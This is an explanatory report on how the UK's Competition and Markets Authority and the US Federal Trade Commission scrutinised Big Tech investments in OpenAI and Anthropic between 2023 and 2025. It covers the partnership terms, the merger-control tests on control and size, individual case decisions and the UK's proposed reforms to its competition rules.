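# Antitrust scrutiny of Big Tech investments in AI labs in the UK and US, 2023 to 2025

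## What were the partnerships, and why did competition authorities look at them?

Between 2019 and 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google invested more than $20 billion in the AI developers OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each investor took a minority stake and combined it with other business, such as renting computing power to the developer, selling its models or licensing its technology. The companies remained legally separate, but competition authorities in the UK and the US wanted to know whether the deals could still have some of the effects of a takeover.

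In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, began examining in December 2023 whether the deals counted as mergers under British law. By March 2025 it had decided that none of them did. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal antitrust agencies, ordered the five companies in January 2024 to answer questions and hand over documents. Its staff published their findings a year later.

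A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can serve as the base for many products. A lab is a company that develops such models, here OpenAI or Anthropic. A cloud provider rents out computing over the internet. In a partnership, as the term is used here, a cloud provider invests in a lab and also supplies it with computing, distributes its models or licenses its technology.

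### Money, chips and customers

Training a foundation model takes far more arithmetic operations than ordinary processors can handle in a reasonable time. Labs therefore use thousands of accelerator chips, which run many operations in parallel. Meta trained its LLaMA model on 2,048 Nvidia chips for 21 days, according to figures collected in the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the initial report of a review the authority opened that May. These chips and the data centres that house them are usually called compute.

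Compute is expensive. The CMA cited estimates of about $4 million for training LLaMA and $100 million for a larger model by Microsoft and Nvidia, along with a press report that OpenAI had spent over $100 million developing GPT-4. These numbers are rough because labs seldom publish their costs. Labs also have to pay for compute after training, because a model uses it to answer each customer's question, a process called inference. Most software costs its owner almost nothing per extra use, but each conversation with a popular chatbot adds to the cost of running it.

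How might a young lab get hold of all this? It could build a data centre, but most labs cannot face the upfront cost. It could apply for time on a public supercomputer, as the company Hugging Face did in France, but each project there needs a research grant, which is no basis for a commercial service. That leaves the cloud providers, and the CMA described three ways of dealing with them:

- Pay the on-demand price. This may be prohibitively expensive, and the provider does not guarantee that enough chips will be free.
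- Commit to buying for a period, typically one or three years, at a lower rate. The lab gets its chips, though it may wait six to nine months for them.
- Form a partnership, which brings cheaper rates and a higher place in the queue.

Partnerships were attractive to AI labs, particularly in 2023, when accelerator chips were scarce. Some of the companies that the CMA consulted called a compute partnership "critically important" for developing foundation models, but only a few had one. Others complained that cloud providers favoured firms they already did business with and served start-ups last.

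Labs also need cash, and they had more options for getting it. The French lab Mistral raised $113 million when it was four weeks old, and the CMA found that smaller developers were generally able to attract investors. But cloud providers can offer both cash and chips, which venture capital funds can't supply in a shortage. They sometimes make part of their investment in credits for their own services.

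The partnerships also helped labs reach customers. A lab can sell subscriptions to its own chatbot, let other businesses' software send requests to its model through an application programming interface (API), or offer the model on a cloud provider's platform, where thousands of businesses already buy their computing. By April 2024 Amazon's and Google's platforms both sold access to Claude, while Microsoft's was the only outside platform to sell OpenAI's models. Microsoft had also built OpenAI's technology into Windows, its Office software and its Bing search engine, which gave OpenAI an audience of a size few start-ups could reach on their own.

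A large cloud provider can supply money, compute and customers in a single contract. Besides a possible return on its shares, it gets a popular model to sell and learns how advanced models work, which helps it improve its hardware. The arrangement is awkward because all three investors also build foundation models. Amazon, for example, was Anthropic's investor, supplier, distributor and competitor at the same time.

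### The three deals

The FTC studied three partnerships because they were, according to public reports, the largest of their kind. The investment figures below come from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the FTC's technology staff.

| | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly reported investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
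| Cloud commitment | OpenAI must buy dedicated supercomputer capacity from Microsoft | Anthropic obtains compute from Amazon | Anthropic obtains compute from Google |
| Type of stake | Capped share of profits; votes limited to ordinary investor protections | Minority stake | Minority stake |
| Exclusive cloud provider? | Yes, until the companies loosened the terms in January 2025 | No | No |

The sums mix money paid with money promised. Google's figure adds $550 million from early 2023 to a later agreement to invest "up to" $2 billion. Microsoft's includes $13 billion in funding commitments, which it has disclosed to shareholders, and $750 million more that the press reported in October 2024. Amazon announced its $8 billion in two equal parts.

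Microsoft's investment built up over five years. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision that closed the British inquiry into that deal, lists $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed amount in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and another undisclosed amount in October 2024. (The authority blanked out the 2021 figure for confidentiality, but since it also gives a total of $13 billion for the first three payments, the missing one must be about $2 billion.)

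According to the FTC, the partnerships required the labs to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud services, so some of the money came back to the investor as revenue.

The deals differed most in exclusivity. Anthropic had two large cloud providers and could, at least in principle, rely on one if the other became difficult, while OpenAI had only Microsoft. After January 2025 Microsoft kept only a right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing capacity, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere, although the API stayed exclusive to Microsoft. Depending on a single supplier can give that supplier influence over a lab that its shareholding would not show, so the CMA looked closely at compute as well as shares and votes.

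### From curiosity to concern

The CMA had been studying foundation models for seven months before it opened its first merger inquiry into one of these deals. For its initial report, published on 18 September 2023, it consulted more than 70 labs, businesses, consumer and industry bodies and academics, and read the public research. It surveyed a young industry without formally defining markets, as it would have to in a competition case.

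At that stage the CMA thought matters could go either way. Many independent firms might compete to produce leading models, with newcomers able to get the inputs they needed. Alternatively, a handful of firms might control those inputs, keep the best models to themselves and charge unfair prices. The authority did not say which of these it expected. It did propose seven principles to steer companies towards the better outcome, which appear in the CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, the press release that accompanied the report:

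- Access: developers can obtain key inputs without unnecessary restrictions.
- Diversity: a range of business models survives, both open and closed.
- Choice: businesses can decide how they use foundation models.
- Flexibility: customers can switch models or use several.
- Fair dealing: companies do not engage in anti-competitive conduct, such as tying products together or favouring their own.
- Transparency: users learn about the risks and limits of what a model generates.
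- Accountability: developers and the businesses that deploy their models answer for what those models give consumers.

These principles had no legal force of their own. The CMA could urge companies to follow them, and it could use its existing powers if a company broke competition or consumer law.

Seven months later, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in a press release, "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns." The release accompanied *AI Foundation Models* (2024), a short update paper published on 11 April 2024. The longer *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) followed on 16 April and set out the evidence. In the meantime, officials had met over 30 interested parties to discuss the first report, held a workshop with 45 people from universities and civil society, and gone back to about 20 parties for updates on the market.

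The update paper named three risks:

1. Firms that control critical inputs, such as compute, data or expertise, may restrict access to protect themselves from competition. Competition lawyers call this foreclosure: shutting rivals out by denying them an input or customers they need.
2. Powerful firms could use their position in existing products, such as phones, search engines or office software, to steer people's choice of AI services.
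3. Partnerships between key players could reinforce or extend the power that large firms already hold.

The law firm Linklaters contrasted the CMA's update paper with the authority's earlier wish to "guide not force" the industry. Another firm, Gilbert + Tobin, thought that partnerships and integrated companies were the main reason for the shift in the CMA's approach, and the update paper supports this view. The CMA had found what it called an interconnected web of over 90 partnerships involving six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia. The same companies were rapidly adding foundation models to products that people already used, and hiring away the people who build the models. In March 2024, Microsoft had recruited the chief executive and other staff of the lab Inflection AI.

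The CMA argued that some large technology firms can shape the market because they control inputs that labs cannot do without and the routes by which models reach customers. It said these firms also have a reason to do so, because AI may disrupt the businesses in which they are now strong.

This argument is sensible, but it is about what firms could do. In 2023 the CMA had listed as an open question whether integrated firms and partners would want to shut out their competitors, and the update paper did not settle it. A cloud provider that turns away rival labs loses their fees. Competition also did not look weak in the spring of 2024. The CMA reported that developers had released over 120 models since September, that Google and Anthropic claimed to match or beat GPT-4 on a number of tests, and that several companies were bringing out alternatives to Nvidia's chips. The CMA was worried about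 whether this would last.

The figure of 90 covers deals since 2019, including those with businesses that use models or supply tools and data, as well as those with labs. The CMA worked from public sources and counted any relationship that either company had described as a partnership or collaboration. An agreement to list a model on a cloud marketplace could therefore be counted alongside Microsoft's $13 billion investment. Most of the deals did not involve a stake of 50% or more. The count shows how often the same six companies appear across the industry, but gives little indication of how much control they have over their partners.

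The CMA accepted that partnerships could give labs access to scarce inputs, bring models to market faster and more widely, and lead to more innovation and efficiency. In the update paper, it added that they might be an "essential ingredient" in the success of independent developers, and that each one had to be judged on its own facts. But the same contract that gives a lab the chips to challenge Google may also give Microsoft or Amazon influence over what the lab does next.

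The CMA published four warning signs to help decide which deals deserved attention. Two were power over an input that model developers need and power in a market where firms use models or could use them. The third was the involvement of highly capable models with significant future potential. The fourth was a deal that gave either partner influence over how the other developed or deployed its models, especially where the two exchanged information and their incentives could align. The Microsoft–OpenAI deal appears to show most of these signs.

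The revised principles reflect the same worry. *CMA Publishes Update on its Initial Review into AI Foundation Models* (Mostyn, Jay and colleagues, 2024), a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, gives the final wording. The CMA had merged flexibility into choice, leaving six principles. It had also added to the access principle that powerful partnerships should not reduce others' ability to compete, and to the fair dealing principle that firms should not use partnerships to insulate themselves from competition.

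The CMA also promised to make more use of its merger powers. Mostyn and colleagues noted that by late April 2024 the CMA was considering four arrangements: Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral, Microsoft's hiring from Inflection, and Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. It considered Google's partnership with Anthropic later.

### When is a partnership a merger?

British merger control is a powerful tool, but the CMA can use it only on deals that meet a legal definition. It can block or change a merger if it finds a substantial lessening of competition, meaning that the deal would leave customers with significantly weaker rivalry between suppliers. Before it can act on such a finding, it must establish that the deal is a "relevant merger situation". Under the Enterprise Act 2002, as it stood in 2024, this took three things:

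1. Two businesses had ceased to be distinct, or were about to. In practice, one had gained a sufficient degree of control over the other.
2. The deal was large enough in UK terms. Either the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million (the turnover test), or the two businesses together supplied or bought at least 25% of some good or service in the UK and the deal added to their share (the share of supply test).
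3. The deal was still to come, or had happened no more than four months earlier. If the parties had kept a completed deal quiet, the four months ran from the time when its main facts became public.

Control was the most difficult question the partnerships raised, because British law recognises three levels of it. The lowest is material influence over a company's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy without a controlling shareholding. The highest is legal control, which normally comes with a majority of the votes.

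An investor can have material influence over a company with far less than a majority of its voting rights. Mostyn and colleagues cite the case of the luxury group Richemont, which was to acquire at most roughly 5 to 10% of the voting rights in the online fashion retailer Farfetch. The CMA still found that Richemont would be able to exercise material influence, partly because it was an important supplier and customer of Farfetch. The same reasoning could apply to an AI lab whose investor also owns the computers it runs on.

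When a company moves from one level of control over another company to a higher one, the law treats the move as a new merger, which the CMA can review. For example, if a cloud provider gains material influence over a lab in one year and de facto control four years later, the CMA can review the later step whether or not it reviewed the earlier one. If the provider stays at the same level, even investing billions more does not create a new merger on this ground.

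This rule matters a great deal for partnerships because companies tend to build them up through successive contracts. It is also hard to apply because, as the CMA conceded, there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. The CMA therefore has to look at how a relationship works in practice as well as at the contract terms.

The four-month limit also means that the CMA may lose the chance to review a deal before the lab's importance is clear. When a partnership begins, the lab may be small, with no products on sale and no obvious importance to British consumers. The CMA believed that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019, but it could no longer review that step, so its inquiry had to focus on whether Microsoft had since gained a higher level of control.

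A lab can also fall below the thresholds in the size tests. Investors may value it at many billions of dollars for what it might earn in future, while its current UK sales are modest. The CMA must then rely on the share of supply test and identify a good or service in which the parties' combined share reaches 25%.

In April 2024 the CMA said that merger rules would not catch every partnership and that companies may have structured some deals to avoid them, though it did not name those deals. It added that a deal outside the rules might still be harmful. A deal can also meet all three conditions without harming competition.

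### What a 6(b) study can do

The FTC instead used Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it demand written answers from a company about its organisation, conduct, management and relations with other companies. It can do so without showing that a merger has taken place or suspecting the company of breaking the law. It has used this power for decades to study business practices that outsiders cannot easily observe.

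The FTC's commissioners voted to send orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The companies supplied information until September 2024, which gave FTC staff access to non-public documents. Some of this material covered the rights each side had obtained and the obligations it had accepted, on which press releases had left large gaps.

The same power does not allow the FTC to block a deal, unwind it or fine anyone. To do any of these, it would have to open an enforcement case and prove a breach of antitrust law. The staff also had to protect trade secrets and confidential business information in what they published, so they combined or anonymised some of the information and warned that a term they described might not appear in all three partnerships.

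The report gives the views of FTC staff, which the commissioners do not necessarily share. It contains no formal legal or economic analysis of the deals, and no assessment of whether any of the five companies had acted illegally.

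## Why did the UK find that it could not review the Anthropic deals?

The CMA decided in the autumn of 2024 that it had no power to review either of the Anthropic partnerships, for different reasons. Amazon's deal was too small under the UK's size tests, so the CMA never settled whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. It could not review Google's deal because it found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Two Microsoft cases from the same year, involving a tiny stake in the French lab Mistral and the hiring of almost everyone at Inflection, help show where the law's limits lie.

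| Deal | Decision | Control | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No material influence | No bearing on the result | Outside the merger rules |
| Microsoft–Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes, over part of Inflection's business | Share of supply above 25% | Reviewed and cleared |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Left undecided | Failed both tests | Outside the merger rules |
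| Google–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | Turnover too low, share of supply left undecided | Outside the merger rules |

### Amazon: too little business in Britain

Companies in the UK do not have to tell the CMA about mergers, so its mergers intelligence team looks for deals worth investigating. The team picked out Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because it saw a reasonable chance that the deal was a merger and would substantially lessen competition. The CMA sent Amazon an enquiry letter on 8 April 2024.

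The CMA's final decision, *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), covers the first $4 billion of Amazon's investment. Amazon paid $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024 for convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, in this case non-voting shares. Anthropic made Amazon its primary cloud provider and agreed to build and run future models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. It also promised to offer its models on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for selling access to foundation models, and let Amazon use them in its own services. None of these arrangements was exclusive.

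Amazon had also obtained rights to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and to raise concerns about them. It disclosed these rights to the CMA on 18 April 2024, in reply to the enquiry letter.

Amazon consistently denied that these arrangements gave it material influence over Anthropic. The CMA thought that consultation rights could contribute to a finding of material influence, as could a contract for compute or distribution if it made the lab dependent on the cloud provider. It did not decide whether Amazon had such influence, because the deal failed the size condition either way.

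The turnover test was not met because Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year did not exceed £70 million. The share of supply test took more work, since the law lets the CMA choose both the product and the way of measuring it. The CMA tried various descriptions of what Amazon and Anthropic both supplied, gathered figures from the two companies and from others, and found none that gave them a combined share of 25%.

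The published decision does not list the descriptions that the CMA tried, but it is easy to see the difficulty. The test requires the deal to add to a share, so both companies must supply the same thing. Amazon was strong in cloud computing, which Anthropic did not sell. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had made this point when the CMA asked for comments. It said that the two companies appeared to overlap only in developing foundation models, where they had over 300 competitors. (A long list of competitors is weak evidence about shares, since a few of them may have most of the customers. But the CMA also ended up without a 25% share.)

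### Google: a close relationship without control

On 18 April 2024, the CMA learned about some of Google's rights by accident, through the Amazon inquiry. Amazon disclosed its own rights the same day. Google and Anthropic set out these Google rights in a side letter, an agreement alongside the main investment contracts. They signed the first version in October 2022 and the latest in August 2024.

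That date probably appears in the decision because the four-month limit does not start until a deal's main facts are public, so the CMA might still have been able to review a letter from 2022 in 2024. The CMA did not have to decide whether it could. According to the timeline in *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), the CMA invited comments on 30 July, opened its formal investigation on 24 October and closed it less than four weeks later.

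In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA first examined the ordinary ways in which an investor influences a company. Google's shares carried no voting rights, and any shares it later received in exchange for its loans would carry none either. Google also had no right to a board seat. The CMA then asked about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic replied that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had ever worked at Google.

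The side letter gave Google a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such a right could confer influence. But other investors had the same or similar rights, and they might want Anthropic to do something different. The CMA concluded that Google was unlikely to have material influence through consultation alone.

The CMA also considered whether Google's expertise might give its opinions extra weight, since a small shareholder can have a lot of influence if the others defer to its judgement. But Amazon, another Anthropic investor, also had considerable expertise, and most of the other investors were sophisticated or had technical knowledge of their own.

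The regulator next considered whether Anthropic depended on Google. Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supplies so that no single company had too much power over it. Amazon was its primary cloud provider, and Google supplied further compute. Customers could reach Claude through Google's platform, Amazon's platform or Anthropic itself, and Anthropic kept raising money from a range of investors. None of the contracts required Anthropic to get Google's consent before taking a particular course of action.

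The CMA said that one or both suppliers could still have material influence over a lab that used two, so it read a large volume of the companies' internal documents. These recorded a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it was technical and concerned how to carry out the compute and distribution agreements. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy.

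This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the documents provide only limited support for it. The legal question is whether Google had the *ability* to influence Anthropic materially, and a company may have an ability that it has not yet used. A lab might also drop a plan because it expects a big investor to object, without anyone writing this down. Under its own guidance, the CMA may consider such self-restraint. The CMA partly acknowledged the problem by calling the documents "not determinative".

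Outsiders cannot easily tell how close the case was because the published text blanks out Google's percentage stake, the share of Anthropic's compute that Google supplied, and two of the three rights it lists from the side letter.

Since the deal did not meet the control test, the CMA did not have to decide whether it met a size test. Anthropic's UK turnover was still below the £70 million threshold. The share of supply test seemed more likely to be met than it had for Amazon, because Google and Anthropic offered two of the world's leading foundation models, but the CMA left it undecided. The CMA said that it could not review the partnership "in its current form", which left it free to look again if Google later acquired votes, a veto or a board seat.

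### Mistral and Inflection

The Mistral case was the easiest of the four. Microsoft would have held less than 1% of the company, according to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, a summary of the CMA's AI cases. The CMA also examined Microsoft's other agreements with Mistral and found them too insignificant to make the lab dependent on Microsoft. It then considered dependence in both Anthropic decisions as well.

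The Inflection deal raised a more unusual question about whether Microsoft had acquired a business or just recruited some people. In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and paid for a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property. Inflection and its shareholders also agreed, for a further payment, not to sue over the hiring. But Microsoft did not buy Inflection, which kept its name, its technology and its chatbot, Pi.

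UK law defines an "enterprise" as all or part of the activities of a business. Following a Supreme Court judgment about the ferry company SeaFrance, the CMA asks whether the buyer gained more than it could have by hiring staff and buying assets separately on the open market. If so, it asks whether the extra benefit exists because those people and assets had already worked together. The buyer must in some sense carry on what the old business was doing.

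Microsoft had several objections, which the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) sets out:

- Each employee had chosen individually to resign and accept an offer. The offers did not depend on one another, and some people stayed or went elsewhere.
- The licence only protected the new recruits from being sued for using what they knew.
- Inflection still owned its products and could sell or license them as it liked.
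- The recruits now worked on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, so Microsoft was not continuing Inflection's business.

The CMA was not persuaded, arguing that AI technology soon becomes obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing it, so the team is the core of the business. The recruits had brought their collective know-how and could continue Inflection's plans for consumer products inside Microsoft. They also had to provide technical support to Inflection. The CMA said that acquiring the team and its know-how would have been enough alone, and that the licence strengthened the case.

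I think it helps to separate this reasoning from the CMA's approach to size, which was more aggressive.

The CMA found that Microsoft and Inflection together received more than 25% of UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Inflection contributed between 0 and 5 percentage points. The CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business because, in its view, Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. ChatGPT presumably supplied much of the total.

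The CMA found that it could review the deal, then cleared it. Pi had a very small share of UK visits and had struggled to gain or keep users. Its selling point was emotional intelligence, but competitors did not see this as much of a threat and could copy Pi's features if customers came to value them. Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage, and none of the potential customers had found anything that made its model more attractive than established ones.

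No court has tested the CMA's view that hiring a team can be a merger, and a company that gets clearance has little reason to appeal. A finding of harm would also have been awkward to act on because, as Linklaters pointed out, the CMA has limited power to make people change employers.

### Was the CMA reaching too far?

CCIA thought that the CMA should not have applied merger law to partnerships like Amazon's. It wanted a "bright line" between deals that give the investor influence and minority investments that bring no control. It suggested objective signs of influence, such as a majority of the equity, board seats or veto rights. Amazon appeared to have none of these.

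CCIA worried mainly about the effect on other deals. An inquiry into a company's conduct starts from a practice that may be harmful, whereas merger control also catches harmless and beneficial investments. If reviews are slow and unpredictable, investors may go elsewhere, and the products they would have funded will never appear. CCIA argued that the CMA could deal with any wider problem through its powers to study markets and police anti-competitive conduct. It added that delaying the partnership would leave Anthropic short of money and make it a weaker competitor.

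Unpredictability is a serious concern, because a company can hardly know in advance whether the CMA will count revenue, users or website visits. In a later submission to the government, *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb complained that the CMA had sometimes "flexed" its tests to reach deals with minimal connection to the UK.

The argument about delay is weaker in this case, because Amazon had already invested the full $4 billion before the CMA sent its enquiry letter. CCIA was also commenting on the partnership "as announced thus far", and Amazon's consultation rights became known only when the CMA asked. A bright-line rule based on votes and board seats would miss these kinds of rights, as well as a lab's dependence on its investor for compute.

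The opposite criticism is that the rules were too narrow to catch important deals. Turnover tests can miss young labs such as Anthropic. In November 2024 the CMA described Claude as one of the world's leading foundation models, yet Anthropic's UK turnover was still under £70 million. The share of supply test is little help when the investor is mainly a supplier, because a cloud provider and a lab may have no large overlap to measure.

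This criticism does not show that either deal was harmful, but the CMA did close its Amazon inquiry without answering the question that had prompted it.

### The 2025 thresholds

Parliament had already changed the size tests by the time the CMA closed the Google case. The changes, in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, took effect on 1 January 2025. The CMA now has three routes to jurisdiction, as Bird & Bird's *UK Merger Control Update Webinar* notes:

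- **Turnover:** the target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million, up from £70 million.
- **Share of supply:** the parties together reach 25% and the deal adds to their share, as before. At least one of them must now have UK turnover above £10 million.
- **Hybrid test:** one party has at least 33% of the supply of some good or service in the UK and UK turnover above £350 million, and another party has a connection with the UK, called a UK nexus.

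The first two changes make it slightly harder for the CMA to review small deals. The hybrid test makes it easier to review deals by very large companies, since the parties don't have to supply the same thing and the target can have modest sales. The UK government's policy briefing *Competition reform* said the legislation would help the CMA examine mergers between businesses in different parts of a supply chain. A cloud provider's investment in a lab fits this description.

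The government first proposed a £100 million turnover threshold for the hybrid test, then raised it to £350 million after consultation. Slaughter and May noted that the government expected the CMA to apply its older thresholds more predictably once it had the new one.

### A worked example: Amazon's 2023 deal under the new rules

The CMA has never applied the 2025 rules to Amazon's original investment, so the following account of how they would have applied is the writer's inference.

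The Anthropic deals would still fail the turnover test under the new rules, because a company with UK sales below £70 million is below the new £100 million threshold too. They would also fail the share of supply test, since the CMA could not find a 25% share and the new rules did not lower that figure.

That leaves the hybrid test. Its turnover part requires UK turnover of more than £350 million, which is roughly $442 million at the exchange rate in the CMA's Google decision (about 79 pence to the dollar). Amazon's worldwide turnover in 2023 was $575 billion, so it would pass this part if the UK brought in a thousandth of its sales, which it surely did. Anthropic was already selling its services in the UK, so it should have had a UK nexus.

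The CMA would still need to show that Amazon supplied at least 33% of a good or service in the UK, which would meet the size condition. Cloud computing and online retail are the obvious candidates, and it would not matter that Anthropic sold neither.

The CMA would then have to decide whether Amazon had material influence. The case would be somewhat stronger than the one against Google, because Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider and the two were developing chips together. But Amazon's notes could convert only into non-voting shares, and Anthropic could also buy compute from Google. The time limit for a review would be another obstacle. Amazon made its first payment almost seven months before it disclosed its consultation rights, so the CMA might have to argue that the rights were among the main facts of the deal and that the time limit began to run only when the CMA learned of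 them.

Even then, the CMA could not block or change the partnership without finding a substantial lessening of competition. It might, for example, try to show that Amazon could keep Claude off rival platforms, or that the two companies would compete less hard on AI models.

For Google the new thresholds would change nothing, because its deal failed on control.

### Proposals to narrow the tests

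The 2024 Act left the meaning of material influence alone. In January 2026 the government proposed to change it, in the Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime*. The consultation paper says that the test can be hard for businesses to predict, especially in minority investments and strategic partnerships. It proposes a closed list of factors that the CMA could consider when assessing either material influence or de facto control:

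- shareholdings or voting rights above a threshold, for example 15%, or of any size in combination with other factors;
- rights to sit on the board or appoint its members;
- special voting rights or vetoes over strategic decisions;
- access to confidential strategic information;
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements.

The last item is broad enough to cover a compute contract and perhaps a right to advise management, so most of the CMA's analysis of Google would fit the list. The list seems to omit the investor's expertise and standing in the industry, which the CMA considered in the Google case and found unimportant.

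The Department for Business and Trade also wanted to limit the ways the CMA can measure a share of supply. The CMA can currently use value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers or "some other criterion, of whatever nature". The proposal would remove the last option. Without it, the Inflection case might have been harder, since the CMA would have had to argue that website visits are a measure of quantity.

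Lawyers disagreed about how much the reforms would achieve. Cleary Gottlieb said they did not go far enough. Norton Rose Fulbright expected little practical difference because so many factors would remain. Linklaters, in *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime*, also called the lists broad, but saw them as a deliberate choice to put certainty ahead of the CMA's ability to catch every potentially harmful deal.

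The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included a Competition Reform Bill to clarify the tests for jurisdiction. Keir Starmer's government, which had proposed the changes, ended later that year. At the end of October 2026 the Department for Business and Trade was still analysing consultation responses and had not published an outcome.

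## Did Microsoft control OpenAI?

The CMA decided on 5 March 2025 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, although it had a high degree of material influence over the lab's commercial policy. That influence dated from 2019, too long ago to review, so the CMA could have reviewed the partnership only if Microsoft had later gained de facto control.

### A narrow question

The CMA had passed up two earlier chances to investigate. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, officials saw no reason to investigate because the industry was young and OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK. Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note on 1 February 2023, around the time of its $10 billion investment. The CMA again took no action, reasoning that Microsoft had probably been able to influence OpenAI since July 2019 and that the new contracts had not changed this.

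An investor's influence over a company can grow from slight to extensive without becoming de facto control, as long as the company still makes its own final decisions.

Microsoft conceded in May 2024 that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The admission did Microsoft little harm, because an influence gained in 2019 was too old for the CMA to review. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. If OpenAI had been right, the CMA could have investigated whether Microsoft acquired material influence in November 2023, which would have been easier to show than control.

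### The events of November 2023

OpenAI was then a non-profit organisation with a profit-making subsidiary, and the non-profit's board could dismiss the chief executive. Three of its six members ran the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the president, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent. The CMA set out what happened next:

- 17 November: the board dismissed Altman and removed both him and Brockman as directors. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did.
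- 19 November: Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI research subsidiary.
- 20 November: a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned.
- 21 November: in the morning, Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to come. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Two of the independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, would leave the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers would join it.
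- 29 November: the changes took effect.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board but appeared to have helped overturn the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. The CMA thought there was a reasonable chance that Microsoft had gained more control over OpenAI, and on 8 December 2023 it invited comments from interested parties.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority was worried about how Microsoft might use control of OpenAI. Microsoft was already strong in cloud computing, office software and desktop operating systems, and customers widely thought OpenAI's models were the best available. Withholding those models might weaken Microsoft's competitors in markets where access to a good model was becoming important. OpenAI was also a potentially important customer for other companies that rent out accelerator chips, and Microsoft might keep that business for itself. Finally, the two companies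 competed directly in developing models and running chatbots.

### Investment and governance

Microsoft had few formal rights over how OpenAI was run. The 2019 and 2021 contracts allowed it to appoint a director to the non-profit, but it never did, and the 2023 contracts removed that right.

According to the CMA, however, the companies' internal documents suggested that Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. The CMA gave two examples, one from before the 2023 contracts and the other from a Microsoft strategy paper of August 2023. The published decision redacts what Microsoft did in the first case and what it was considering in the second. It also redacts which right OpenAI thought Microsoft had an incentive to use as leverage over OpenAI's restructuring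 plans.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November. The board's reasons for dismissing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft, which had very little direct contact with the board afterwards. OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition. After the board agreed in principle to take Altman back, Microsoft gave its views on the new directors through Altman, but its role was not decisive.

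The CMA also accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. This fits awkwardly with the rest of the finding, because the staff's threat to leave was much more credible when a rich company had offered them all jobs. But Microsoft's support could have been necessary for his return without giving Microsoft the power to dictate it. A company that controlled OpenAI would be very unlikely to learn of the chief executive's dismissal only within an hour of the public announcement.

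The board's dismissal of Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 is good evidence that Microsoft did not control the board that day. It is weaker evidence about the period afterwards, when the board had new members and everyone at OpenAI had seen what Microsoft could do. For that period, the CMA relied on later developments. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. The board grew from four members to ten by January 2025, most of them independent. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Microsoft, Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged a credit line with a group of banks, which left it less dependent on Microsoft for money.

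### Compute

Microsoft's most obvious source of influence over OpenAI was computing power. For years OpenAI could buy it only from Microsoft, while its needs grew rapidly. The CMA found that Microsoft could use this dependence to put significant pressure on OpenAI, which might make the lab less inclined to act independently. The arrangement had also affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

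It is hard to tell from the published text how Microsoft applied the pressure. In one footnote, the CMA says that Microsoft was in a position to do something with OpenAI's compute supply, but redacts what. The CMA also redacted most of OpenAI's evidence on the subject.

In January 2025 the companies replaced most of this exclusivity with a right of first refusal. Microsoft also let OpenAI build more capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This allowed for Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres for OpenAI in the US. But OpenAI also made a large new commitment to buy from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

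The CMA thought these changes reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft, but concluded that Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

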